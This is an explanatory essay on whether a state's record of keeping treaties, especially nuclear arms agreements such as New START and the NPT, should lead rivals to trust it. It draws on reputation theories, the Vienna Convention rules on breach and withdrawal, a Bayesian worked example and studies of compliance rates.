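# Can a state's record of keeping treaties make rivals trust it? Arms control and technology agreements

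## What counts as keeping a treaty, and why do rivals look at the record?

A treaty is a formal agreement between sovereign states, usually in writing, that creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, put the number of treaties in effect at roughly 3,000 multilateral and 27,000 bilateral. In arms control treaties, potential enemies agree to limit certain weapons, destroy them or never acquire them. A government that signs one gives up something it could have used against a rival on the understanding that the rival will do the same, so it wants to know whether the rival will keep its word.

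One common way to judge whether a rival will keep a treaty is to look at its compliance record, meaning what others know of how it has behaved under the agreements it accepted. In June 2020, just before arms talks with Russia, the US envoy Marshall Billingslea complained to The Washington Times (2020) of Russia's "abysmal track record in complying with its promises". His government counted nine major failures to comply and one treaty that Moscow was keeping. That treaty was New START, the 2010 agreement limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and Billingslea still called its extension uncertain.

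The two governments did extend the treaty, but only until 5 February 2026, when it expired, according to Liang and Flatoff's *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference*. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump had turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two sides negotiated a new one. On 19 November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Negotiations on new limits have not begun. If they do, each government will have to decide how much weight to give the others' past conduct.

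### No authority above the parties

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets general rules for making, reading and ending treaties. In the British foreign ministry's official text, FCDO (1980), Article 26 requires parties to perform every treaty in force "in good faith", and Article 27 forbids them to use their own domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. But no standing authority can force states to follow these rules in the way that courts and police can enforce a contract between people.

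According to Simmons, most scholars of international relations conclude that treaties have to be self-enforcing. Each party keeps the agreement as long as it gains more from continuing than from breaking it, and the parties punish a breach themselves, chiefly by cutting off the violator's benefits from the agreement. These penalties can be heavy, but they depend on other states being willing to impose them.

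A government may sincerely intend to keep a promise when it makes one, but find years later that it would gain by breaking it. So each party has to forecast the other's conduct. It can study the other's interests, its weapons programmes, and the political losses it accepted to join, since a government that fought a damaging battle at home for ratification probably means to comply. The past record is further evidence, though scholars disagree about how informative it is.

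### Breaking, suspending and leaving

Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, uses the political scientist Oran Young's definition, under which a state complies when its behaviour conforms to what is prescribed and violates when it departs from it significantly. The U.S. State Department's yearly assessment of other states, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), uses more exact terms. It defines a violation as any act or omission contrary to a state's obligations under a legally binding agreement. Officials use "adherence" for promises that are only political, and "compliance concern" when they suspect a breach but the facts or the law remain unclear.

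A state can violate a treaty only while the treaty binds it. It can also escape the treaty's intended restraint in other ways, and a rival judging its record needs to distinguish these from violations.

Secret violations do the most harm to the other parties, who keep restraining themselves while the violator gains a forbidden capability. An open violation lets them respond, though the two sides may disagree about whether it is a violation. Russia announced in February 2023 that it would suspend its participation in New START. The State Department treated what followed as "ongoing violations". As countermeasures, the United States withheld data, notifications and missile-test telemetry and stopped facilitating Russian inspections, while staying within the treaty's limits on weapons. Both governments had stopped carrying out parts of the treaty, but the United States considered only Russia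 in violation. It called its own steps lawful because it had given notice and they were proportionate and reversible.

The Vienna Convention allows parties to suspend a treaty if the treaty provides for it or all the parties consent. Suspension temporarily frees them from their obligations under the treaty, but they must not do anything that would obstruct its resumption. The United States relied on a different ground, a fundamental change of circumstances, when it suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in December 2023. Russia had left that treaty a month earlier and was at war with Ukraine, another party.

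Withdrawal means leaving an agreement openly, usually under a clause that allows exit after notice. If a treaty has no such clause, Article 56 of the Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and the departing state must give twelve months' notice. Once a withdrawal takes effect, the state has no further duty to perform, but leaving does not erase its earlier violations. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement under which every party except five recognised nuclear powers agrees not to acquire nuclear weapons. The State Department still records North Korea as having been in violation when it made the announcement.

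A party that lets a treaty expire has kept its word, because it has neither breached the treaty nor withdrawn from it, although its rival then faces the same absence of limits as it would after a withdrawal.

The hardest state to score is one that obeys a treaty's text but defeats its purpose. Article II of the NPT forbids non-nuclear states to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons. *Going, Going, Gone?* (Evans, 2021) found wide though not universal support for reading "manufacture" narrowly, as the physical making of a weapon or at most of its key components. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union proposed to forbid "preparing to manufacture" as well, but the American delegation rejected the idea. On the narrow reading, a country can make substantial progress towards a bomb without breaking Article II. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention partly addresses this problem by requiring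 parties to interpret a treaty in the light of its "object and purpose", but rivals can argue about the purpose as easily as about the words. Simmons also pointed out that every party may comply with a badly designed agreement without improving the problem it was meant to solve.

### The "supreme interests" exit

Nuclear arms treaties generally contain much the same exit clause. It first appeared in the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The text in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice to the other parties if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with what the treaty covers have endangered its country's "supreme interest". The NPT's negotiators copied this clause and also required a departing state to notify the United Nations Security Council and identify the events.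 *Article IX* of the later Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty requires six months' notice.

The negotiators deliberately left the wording of the NPT's withdrawal clause vague. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, recounted that Soviet diplomats thought the clause unnecessary because they believed a sovereign state could always leave, and feared that writing this down might suggest otherwise. The Americans insisted that the Senate would not ratify the treaty without it. Neither side wanted to define "extraordinary events", since vague wording let them allude to the conduct of outsiders such as China without naming anyone. Egypt argued that a state should be free to leave only if another party had failed to observe the treaty or a third state was supplying nuclear weapons. Brazil wanted broader grounds, including circumstances that might arise later.

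The clause requires that the events be extraordinary, relate to the treaty's subject, and have put the country's supreme interests at risk. But the words "if it decides" let the departing state judge all three conditions, and Evans found no procedure in the NPT for reviewing its decision. The only legal limit is good faith, which rules out a pretext. Cohn (1989), in *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, argued that this limit must have some force, because otherwise the clause would cancel the duty to keep treaties. In practice, this limit is hard to apply to a government that claims to feel threatened. The Security Council may discuss a withdrawal and may treat it as a threat to peace, but the NPT gives it no power to block one. When North Korea gave notice in 2003, the Council did nothing, which the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* criticized.

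### Material breach

A state that catches its partner cheating can also invoke Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, which covers a "material breach". This is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If the treaty has two parties, the injured one may terminate it or suspend all or part of it. If it has more than two, the other parties may do so by unanimous agreement, and a party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party may also suspend the treaty for itself if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". This provision suits arms treaties well because one state's hidden arsenal can make every state that disarmed less secure.

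A breach can end the treaty only if the injured state invokes it. Under Article 45, that state loses the right to do so if it learns the facts and then acts as though the treaty still stood. It must notify the other parties and, except in urgent cases, wait three months. If one of them objects, they must look for a peaceful settlement, and after a year without one either side can begin conciliation. The Convention sends disputes to the International Court of Justice only when they concern peremptory norms, the few rules from which no treaty may depart. So unless the treaty itself provides for a court, the accuser can act on its own finding without a judge ruling on whether the breach happened, and the accused can go on denying it.

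### Trust, confidence and firmness

Trust, in the strict sense, means expecting another party to behave well without having proof that it will. Confidence is less demanding, and is often what people mean when they say that a treaty needs trust. It can rest on verification, which is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party is complying, or on enforcement that would impose penalties for cheating. A government may therefore have a good deal of confidence in a rival that it does not trust at all.

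The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires its non-nuclear members to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to show that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The basic safeguards agreements proved weak at detecting undeclared activity, so in 1997 the agency drew up an Additional Protocol that gives its inspectors wider access to information and places. The State Department counted 142 states with an Additional Protocol in force by the end of 2024. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspectorate, and the United States rejected a proposed verification protocol for it, so its parties have to rely far more on their own intelligence services and on trust.

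American officials tend to ask for confidence. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary responsible for arms control, told the Senate in March 2026 that he would seek "verifiable and enforceable" agreements (*Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). Critics of arms control, whose case the Congressional Research Service sets out in *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), add that without strict enforcement the United States may keep to the terms while others do not.

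A record of keeping treaties is also easy to confuse with a record of standing firm in crises. Simmons separated compliance with an agreement from giving way to an adversary's demands. A state that carries out its threats and defends its allies may earn a reputation for resolve, which helps a rival predict what will happen if it attacks. The rival can infer little from that reputation about whether the same state will leave a banned missile unbuilt when nobody is looking. A leader might even quit a treaty precisely to look tough. Someone who argues that a country's "credibility" is at stake could mean either kind of record.

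### Who judges compliance

Other governments do much of the judging. US law requires the president to report to Congress each year on how well states, including the United States, have kept their arms control commitments. The State Department prepares the report with the concurrence of the Director of National Intelligence, and puts some findings in classified annexes that outsiders cannot check. In the 2025 edition, the department found the United States in compliance with all its obligations. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for accusing other states on little evidence while the administration was dismantling its own commitments. Ford (2020), then an assistant secretary of state, observed in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* that Moscow's failures over 35 years had closely followed the rise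 and fall of international tension. He presented this as a pattern in Russian conduct, but it could also partly reflect how hard US officials looked for violations, and how willing they were to accuse Moscow, when relations were bad.

An international body has less of a stake in the verdict, but it judges only what its mandate covers. In 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and facilities as its safeguards agreement required. In 2015 the agency said it had found no credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with possible military work. Evans concluded in 2021 that Iran was keeping its promise under Article II not to make nuclear weapons. A critic of Iran can accurately quote the first finding and a defender the other two, because Iran had broken one duty and, on the narrow reading of "manufacture", kept another.

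States also make compliance harder to judge by acting ambiguously on purpose and by writing treaties loosely enough that each side can keep its own interpretation. No one has settled how to count the times a state could have cheated but did not, so rivals cannot agree on a score for its record. Some disputes are about facts, though, and better evidence can settle those. If two rivals agreed that one of them had kept its earlier treaties, would that give the other a reason to rely on the next one?

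## What can past compliance tell a rival about future compliance?

According to the standard theory of reputation in international relations, a state's record of keeping treaties makes rivals more likely to trust it. Reputation here means what other states expect of a state because of its past conduct. A breach lowers those expectations, and other states then refuse new agreements with the violator or offer it worse terms. A good record is therefore both evidence of how a state will behave and an asset it would lose by cheating.

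Keohane's (1984) well-known version of this theory, in *After Hegemony*, compares governments to people buying used cars. A buyer who cannot tell a sound car from a defective one will offer less for both, so some sales that would have suited both sides never happen. A government considering a treaty has the same difficulty, because the other government knows far more about its own intention to comply. If nothing settles the doubt, a cautious government will value the deal less or reject it. A record of kept agreements gives it some evidence of the other government's intentions.

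Keohane wanted to explain why a self-interested government would obey a rule it could gain by breaking. Fear of retaliation is part of the answer, but he thought it unreliable. Retaliating also hurts the country that does it, and when a breach does a little harm to many countries, none of them has much reason to act. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade agreement of the time, let its members retaliate, but they had used that provision only once, without success. The fear of setting a bad precedent is weaker still, because the harm falls on everyone while the violator keeps the gain. A bad reputation harms only the violator, so even a government with no sense of honour has a reason to keep an agreement that has turned out badly, as long as it expects to want other agreements later.

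This incentive depends on governments watching one another and adjusting their terms to what they see. Keohane, crediting an earlier writer named Heymann, noted that the incentive works only when a state's actions are not secret and others can still retaliate effectively. A government can hardly hide a tariff from the foreign firms that have to pay it, but it may be able to hide a laboratory working on a banned weapon. So the theory fits arms control less well than the trade and monetary agreements that Keohane mainly wrote about.

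Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, argued that a state with a good reputation can make more credible promises and so extract larger concessions in return for them. He described reputation as "a thumb on the scale", one influence among many, which stronger incentives can outweigh. He thought that this happens more often in national security than in trade. His 2008 book, *How International Law Works*, developed the theory at length. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, read the book as making reputation a major cause of compliance, perhaps the primary one, and thought that this overstated its importance.

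### One reputation or several?

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, pointed out that states generally comply fairly well with their agreements but often do much worse, and that the same state may keep some agreements much better than others. They found this hard to reconcile with the idea that a state has a single reputation. If every breach damaged a state's standing under all its agreements, states would hardly ever commit one. And if reliability were part of a nation's character, a state should be about equally reliable in every field. A state might instead build its reputation strategically, taking more care over it in some fields than in others, but its partners would notice the difference and judge it separately in each field.

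Downs and Jones base their own explanation on the burden of complying, which rises and falls after a state has signed. A recession may make it harder to repay a loan on time but have quite a different effect on compliance with a pesticide agreement. Some treaties are also harder for certain countries to carry out. The convention on trade in endangered species is far more burdensome for the United States, with its size and busy borders, than for Switzerland. States also value some agreements more than others, and will tolerate a larger increase in the burden before they abandon one that brings them large benefits.

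Downs and Jones concluded that when a state breaks an agreement, other states have reason to revise their expectations only about agreements that face the same or similar shifts in the burden of compliance and that the violator values the same or less.

Suppose, for example, that a state gains 10 from one treaty and 3 from another, and that the same events raise the burden of complying with both. If each burden rises to 5, the state will break the treaty worth 3 and keep the one worth 10, so its partners in the more valuable treaty have no new reason to worry. But if it breaks the treaty worth 10, the burden must have passed 10, and its partners in the lesser treaty should expect a breach as well. Similarly, if the state keeps the lesser treaty when the burden is high, it would probably keep the greater one too, but keeping the greater one doesn't show that it would keep the lesser.

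People make similar distinctions in daily life. Downs and Jones imagined hiring a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then botches a website. If he has just moved into the neighbourhood, you might decide he is untrustworthy and drop your plan to have him look after your house. If you have known him since childhood and he has always done his work faithfully, you will probably conclude only that he is bad at programming.

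Downs and Jones also gave examples from diplomacy. The United States was behind on its United Nations dues while it paid its bills to NATO, and officials in each organisation dealt with it according to its record there. The United States and its European allies quarrelled over banana sales while jointly fighting Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia, and the quarrel did little to hinder the war effort. When a small Haitian force prevented American troops from landing at Port-au-Prince, one US policymaker lamented the blow to American credibility. Downs and Jones doubted that anyone then felt a need to reassure Germany, since no German official would have supposed that Washington valued its commitments in Haiti and Germany equally.

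States sometimes punish a breach in one field by withdrawing cooperation in another, as they did when they imposed sanctions on Iraq for violating its agreement on weapons inspections. Downs and Jones regarded this as coercion. Governments that impose sanctions withdraw cooperation where the loss will hurt the violator most. If they were acting out of worry about its reliability, they would cut back where they had the most to lose from another breach.

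Their theory gives rivals some reason to look at a state's record on arms treaties in particular. When relations between two rivals worsen, both have more to lose from limits on their weapons, probably under several treaties at once. Ford linked Russian failures to comply with international tension, which would fit this pattern if the American findings are right. So a state's breach of one arms treaty is fair evidence that it may breach another, unless it values the other much more. A record of honouring trade agreements is weaker evidence, because other pressures usually decide whether a state keeps them.

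A government has to estimate how much its rival values each treaty and what might make that treaty easier or harder to keep, which is difficult. Downs and Jones conceded that their model requires a lot of information and that states may not draw such fine distinctions. They also made an exception for new states and new regimes, which have not had time to develop separate reputations. Other states are likely to test them on agreements of modest importance before risking more. A newcomer has many chances to show where it is and isn't reliable in trade, but fewer in security. Downs and Jones suggested that this might partly explain why people in the security field disagree so much about how a particular act affects a state's reputation.

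Guzman thought reputation still mattered even if a state had separate reputations in different areas. Suppose the United States wants many more trade agreements and few environmental ones. If its trade reputation depends only on its conduct in trade, each trade violation damages that reputation more than it would damage a single reputation based on all its conduct. The United States then has a stronger incentive to comply with trade agreements and a weaker one to comply with environmental agreements.

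In his 2008 book he also argued that the effects of a breach spread, weakening as they go, like ripples on a lake. On this view, a state that breaks one agreement probably values the benefits of future cooperation less, which should make it somewhat less reliable in other fields too.

Brewster answered that breaking an agreement in one field need not make a state more likely to break agreements in others, and might make it less likely to. If a Green Party won an election and the new government broke a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules, other states would have good reason to expect it to keep environmental treaties better than its predecessor did. The breach would reflect a change in the state's goals, not a general disregard for legal promises or for the future.

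Brewster also complained that Guzman's theory was too loose to disprove. In 2002, the United States raised tariffs on steel in violation of World Trade Organization rules. Using Guzman's approach, one could argue that this damaged American prospects for trade, security and human rights agreements for many administrations to come. One could equally argue that it affected only what others expected of the Bush administration on steel and a few other politically sensitive products. Her longer article, *Unpacking the State's Reputation* (2009), calls this use of reputation counterproductive because it makes the claims of scholars who explain compliance by self-interest "invariably correct".

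Her criticism applies to Guzman's ripples, since he did not say how fast they fade. Downs and Jones, by contrast, made a testable prediction that a state's breach of a minor treaty will not alarm its partners in a major one. Whether governments really reason this way is a question for the historical evidence.

### A state's record or a government's?

Treaties bind states even when their governments change, but the government in office decides whether to comply. New START outlasted the terms of both presidents who signed it in 2010. Brewster argued that the standard theory is wrong to treat a state as one very long-lived person.

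A government with two years left in office has little reason to protect benefits that only its successors will enjoy. Brewster suggested that an American president might value the country's reputation more in the first year in office than in a year of re-election. Loyalty to a party can extend a leader's concern beyond his own time in power, but parties have to win elections too. A long tenure doesn't show that a leader planned for one. Gerhard Schröder remained German chancellor until 2005, although most commentators had expected him to lose in 2002. A dictator who feels secure may care about his country's reputation for decades ahead, while one who faces a crisis at home may care only about surviving it.

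A change of government also affects how much others can learn from the record. Brewster gave the example of the detainees at Guantanamo Bay. Many commentators said their treatment violated the Geneva Conventions and damaged the American reputation for compliance. How hard the damage would be to repair depends on what other states thought had caused it. If they blamed the Bush administration's policies, a new president with different views could repair it fairly easily. If they concluded that American voters would support such policies, voters would have to elect more moderate leaders repeatedly to repair it. If they blamed a constitution that gives the president wide freedom in foreign affairs, especially in wartime, only a constitutional change or a long history of better practice would help.

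A good record may not work well as both evidence of future compliance and something a government fears losing. If the record reflects a country's lasting institutions, it may be good evidence, but no single government can do much to improve or ruin it, so it gives that government little reason to comply. Brewster wrote that such a reputation is probably an indicator of compliance and not a cause of it. A government has more reason to comply when the record reflects its own choices, but that record loses much of its value as evidence when the government falls.

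A rival should therefore find out who was in power when the state kept its word. Twenty years of compliance under several governments with different aims is better evidence about the state than twenty years under one leader, which may reflect only that leader's policy. Elections at least let outsiders see when a new government takes over, while a closed government can change its mind without anyone outside noticing. Keohane argued that secrecy puts closed governments at a disadvantage, because potential partners cannot tell how committed they are and so value their promises less. But he added that an open government that sends many conflicting messages may look unable to carry out what its leaders have agreed.

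### What does a violator stand to lose?

Reputation can deter a breach only if other states act on their lower opinion of the violator. In principle, they could threaten to end an agreement permanently after a single violation and never negotiate another, which game theorists call the "grim strategy". Downs and Jones found few if any cases of states doing this in the history of international cooperation.

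One explanation for modest penalties is that permanent punishment also hurts those who inflict it. Downs and Jones described a group of oil-producing countries that agree to limit production and to abandon the limits for good if anyone cheats. One country cheats because its leader needs money to put down a rebellion, and the others carry out their threat. Later, the cheat's president points out that her country has lost more than it gained by cheating, and that everyone would be better off if they restored the limits. If the members can foresee this conversation, none will believe the original threat. Downs and Jones preferred a simpler explanation, that governments agree on modest penalties because they expect to want some leeway themselves one day.

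A violator may also be too important to leave out. Guzman argued that reputation should work well in large treaties that protect something everyone shares, such as the climate, because every injured state can lower its opinion of the violator without hurting itself. Brewster replied that acting on that opinion by excluding the violator would defeat the treaty's purpose. If a country misses its emissions targets, shutting it out of the next climate agreement would harm the climate more than the original breach did. She made the same argument about threats to exclude states from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

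Rivals negotiating over arms have even less choice of partner. Only Russia can limit Russian missiles, so if Russia has a poor record, the United States cannot make the same agreement with a more reliable state. It can ask for more inspections, offer smaller concessions, or do without a treaty, though doing without one penalizes Russia only if Russia wanted it.

*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, an article on security, criticises others for measuring reputational damage only by the treaties that a violator can no longer join. It proposes that violations of international law also serve as focal points for identifying security threats. If so, a violation could harm even a state that wants no more treaties. The political scientist Alexander Thompson thought Guzman had paid too little attention to enforcement. According to the editors' foreword to *Symposium on Andrew Guzman's How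 International Law Works* (2009), Thompson argued that concern for reputation, among other things, gives states substantial incentives to enforce agreements, especially when many take part.

### When is a clean record informative?

A rival may learn little from a state's past compliance, even if the same government is still in power and the next treaty closely resembles the last one. Guzman gave the example of a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other. Both would keep it perfectly, but nobody would trust either of them more as a result, because neither had any wish to invade. Other states may also learn little from a breach they already expected, such as when a state falls short of an environmental treaty because a civil war has made parts of the country too dangerous for environmental officials to enter.

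In Guzman's model, a state's reputation is the largest gain that others believe it would give up to keep its word. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they put this figure at 10 for a state with a good reputation and at 4 for a state with a bad one. If breaking a treaty would bring a gain of 2, they expect both states to comply and learn nothing new when both do. If the gain would be 15, they expect both to break the treaty, so a breach damages neither reputation. If it would be 7, they expect only the first state to comply, so its reputation suffers if it cheats, and the second state's reputation improves if it complies.

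Guzman assumed that observers know how much each state would gain by cheating. He acknowledged that this was a strong assumption, and in arms control it is often unrealistic. A state that has never built a banned weapon may have resisted a strong temptation, or it may have had no use for the weapon, and its rival may be unable to tell which.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. The following example is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real state. A state is either "faithful" or "opportunist", and its rival begins by thinking the two equally likely. In an easy year, when there is little to gain from cheating, a faithful state complies with probability 0.99 and an opportunist with probability 0.97. The rival multiplies the odds that the state is faithful by the ratio of the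 two probabilities:

new odds = old odds × (0.99 ÷ 0.97)

Each year without a breach multiplies the odds that the state is faithful by about 1.02. After twenty such years, the odds have risen from 1 to about 1.5, and the probability from 50 percent to about 60 percent. The rival learns rather little from two decades without a breach, because an opportunist would probably have behaved the same way.

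Suppose instead that the state faces two hard tests, occasions when cheating would bring a large gain. A faithful state still complies with probability 0.99, but an opportunist complies only half the time. Each test the state passes nearly doubles the odds that it is faithful, and after two the probability is about 80 percent. The rival would need to see about 67 easy years without a violation to become equally confident.

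The calculation so far assumes that the rival detects every breach. If half of all breaches go undetected, an opportunist appears to comply in an easy year with probability 0.985 (the 0.97 chance that it complies plus half of the 0.03 chance that it cheats), compared with 0.995 for a faithful state. Twenty apparently clean years then raise the probability that the state is faithful to only about 55 percent. Poor detection weakens the evidence from the hard tests even more, because an opportunist has a good chance of cheating in them undetected.

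| What the rival has seen | Probability that the state is faithful, if every breach is visible | The same, if half of all breaches go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| Twenty clean easy years | 60% | 55% |
| Two hard tests passed | 80% | 64% |

In this example, a breach changes the probability much more than compliance does. If the rival detects one breach in an easy year after twenty clean ones, the probability drops from 60 percent to about 33 percent, well below where it began. A breach in a hard test would lower it from 60 percent to about 3 percent.

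The rival wants to know whether the state will comply the next time cheating is tempting. With no record to go on, it would put the chance of the state passing such a hard test at about 75 percent, since even an opportunist passes half of them. Twenty years of compliance when cheating was not tempting, and when any breach would have been seen, raise the estimate to about 79 percent. Passing two hard tests raises it to about 89 percent.

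These figures depend on assumptions that real rivals cannot take for granted. The example has only two types of state, neither ever changes, and the rival knows exactly how each would behave. A cleverer opportunist might pass the early tests so that it can exploit its good name later, a possibility the economist Joel Sobel has modelled. The example also treats all hard tests as equally hard. In Guzman's terms, a state that gives up a gain of 7 to keep its word has shown that it will resist temptations up to that size, but its rival still has to guess whether it would resist a temptation of 15.

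A rival learns most from a state's past compliance when the state was tempted to cheat and the rival would have detected it. Ten years in which a state went without a weapon it badly wanted, under close inspection, may be better evidence than fifty years in which it had nothing to gain by building one.

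## How often do states keep their agreements, and what do the high rates show?

Most scholars who have studied the question think that states usually keep their agreements. In the best-known statement of this view, the American lawyer Louis Henkin wrote in *How Nations Behave* that nearly every state meets nearly all its obligations nearly all the time. Even some writers who doubted the power of international law have agreed. Hans Morgenthau, who thought that power and interest govern what states do, admitted in a passage quoted by Simmons that states had mostly observed international law scrupulously over four centuries. Morgenthau attributed this to shared interests and the balance of power, and little of it to the law itself.

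If Henkin was right, a government negotiating with a rival might start by assuming that the rival will comply. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on why states comply so often.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American legal scholars, gave an optimistic explanation of breaches. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) quotes them as saying that a breach is "perhaps not even usually" an act of deliberate defiance. They thought most breaches happened because the treaty was vague, the state lacked the money or staff to carry it out, or social and economic conditions had changed in ways no government controls. So they wanted the parties to treat a breach as a shared problem and solve it with better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about each party's actions. They had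 little faith in sanctions, which work mainly against weak states and can set off a long series of retaliations.

### States choose what they sign

Downs and colleagues called this the "managerial" view. They accepted that states had generally complied with their treaties, with little enforcement. But they argued that neither fact shows how states would behave under a more demanding treaty, because states choose which treaties to make. Governments rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break. If they mostly agree to do what they already intended, they will comply even without the threat of punishment.

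"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" illustrates the problem with high compliance rates through a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting the music budget has done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a neighbouring district that has made no cuts. She hears about the same small number of mistakes in both, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with less time to rehearse may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler, to avoid embarrassing themselves. She cannot judge the effect of the cuts unless she allows for how hard the music was.

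A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggested estimating it from the situation when the states signed or from the trend in the years before. They admitted that both estimates are crude.

They used a simple model of tariffs to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries each charge a tariff of 100 percent. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain still more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. If one cheats, the other punishes it by going back to high tariffs for a number of periods. The discount factor is 0.95, which means that each country values a benefit in the next period at 95 percent of the same benefit now. In a model of this kind, cheating does not pay as long as:

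gain from cheating once ≤ (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ) × benefit of the treaty per period

Here n is the number of periods the punishment lasts. With two periods, the sum in brackets is about 1.85. It grows as the punishment gets longer but never exceeds 19. So even a threat to end the treaty for good cannot deter a country that would gain more than 19 times the treaty's benefit per period by cheating once.

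As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. In an example from Downs and colleagues, a tariff cut of only 5 percent needs two periods of punishment to hold. Longer punishments support larger cuts, but even permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37 percent. These figures depend on the gains assumed in the example, so a different pair of countries would have a different limit. Since governments hardly ever punish a breach permanently, the practical limit would be lower.

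### Were the nuclear arms treaties deep?

Downs and colleagues then looked at American arms agreements since 1945 and found that few of the earlier ones had required much change. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of launchers for land-based long-range missiles. The United States was not building any more at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Both could add submarine-launched missiles and improve the weapons they had.

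SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, required each side to reduce its launchers and bombers. But it let the number of land-based missiles carrying several warheads rise by 40 percent by 1985. Total nuclear weapons could grow by 50 to 70 percent, counting the cruise missiles allowed on bombers. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat saw a "remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and what both sides had already planned to build. Compliance with limits like these is weak evidence that either side would have given up a weapon it wanted.

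The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 look much deeper. INF eliminated a whole class of missiles, and START cut the long-range missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 percent and their warheads by about 40 percent. Neither treaty provided for penalties, so they seem to show that rivals can make deep cuts without enforcement. Downs and colleagues conceded that such agreements exist, but doubted that these two were as deep as they looked. The cuts look large compared with what the Soviet Union had been building, but by 1996 the Soviet Union no longer existed. They likened using that baseline to measuring NATO's depth by comparing Germany's behaviour as a member with its behaviour during the Second World War.

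This doubt is stronger for START, which took effect after the Soviet Union had collapsed, than for INF. Both sides had destroyed their INF missiles by mid-1991, while the Soviet Union still existed, though Mikhail Gorbachev had by then greatly changed its foreign policy. The argument would also be circular if a critic assumed that any treaty states kept must have been shallow, because then no record of compliance could count against the theory. Downs and colleagues saw a similar danger in trying to guess the incentives behind every possible treaty, and turned to cases where rules had become stricter over time.

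In trade, governments strengthened enforcement as they agreed to larger commitments. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. When members agreed to lower many more trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling stands unless every member votes to reject it.

In another example, international rules from 1954 to 1978 limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and allowed ports to detain ships without the right certificate. A day's detention cost an operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. The change also supports part of the managerial view, because inspectors can check a ship's tanks much more easily than its discharges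 in mid-ocean.

The naval treaties were the most ambitious arms treaties of the interwar period, and they also had some of the worst violations. Downs and colleagues thought it implausible that vague wording or lack of capacity was the main cause. They expected violations to be better evidence than compliance rates of what motivates states, because treaties that states are tempted to break should produce a disproportionate share of violations even if states sign few such treaties.

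They thought changes in technology, prices and ideas had done more for international cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A deep agreement can survive without penalties if one of these changes removes the reason to cheat. But a government that wants an agreement now has few ways to bring about such a change.

### Do treaties change behaviour or select willing states?

One way to test the selection argument is to compare states that accepted an obligation with similar states that did not. Simmons (2000) did this in *International Law and State Behavior* for Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. A country that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions such as imports and interest. Acceptance is voluntary and permanent, and the Fund offers no direct reward for it and seldom punishes a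 breach. Countries do break the promise, and the Dominican Republic restricted payments in all 31 years in her data.

Simmons used a statistical model of yearly data on 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 to estimate the chance that a country would restrict payments. The model allowed for the country's growth, trade balance, reserves, use of Fund loans and the time since its last restriction. The chance was 87 percent for a country that had not accepted Article VIII and 69 percent for an otherwise identical country that had. The effect peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country had lifted its restrictions, and had almost vanished after six years. She concluded that governments complied to protect their reputation with investors, who could take their business elsewhere.

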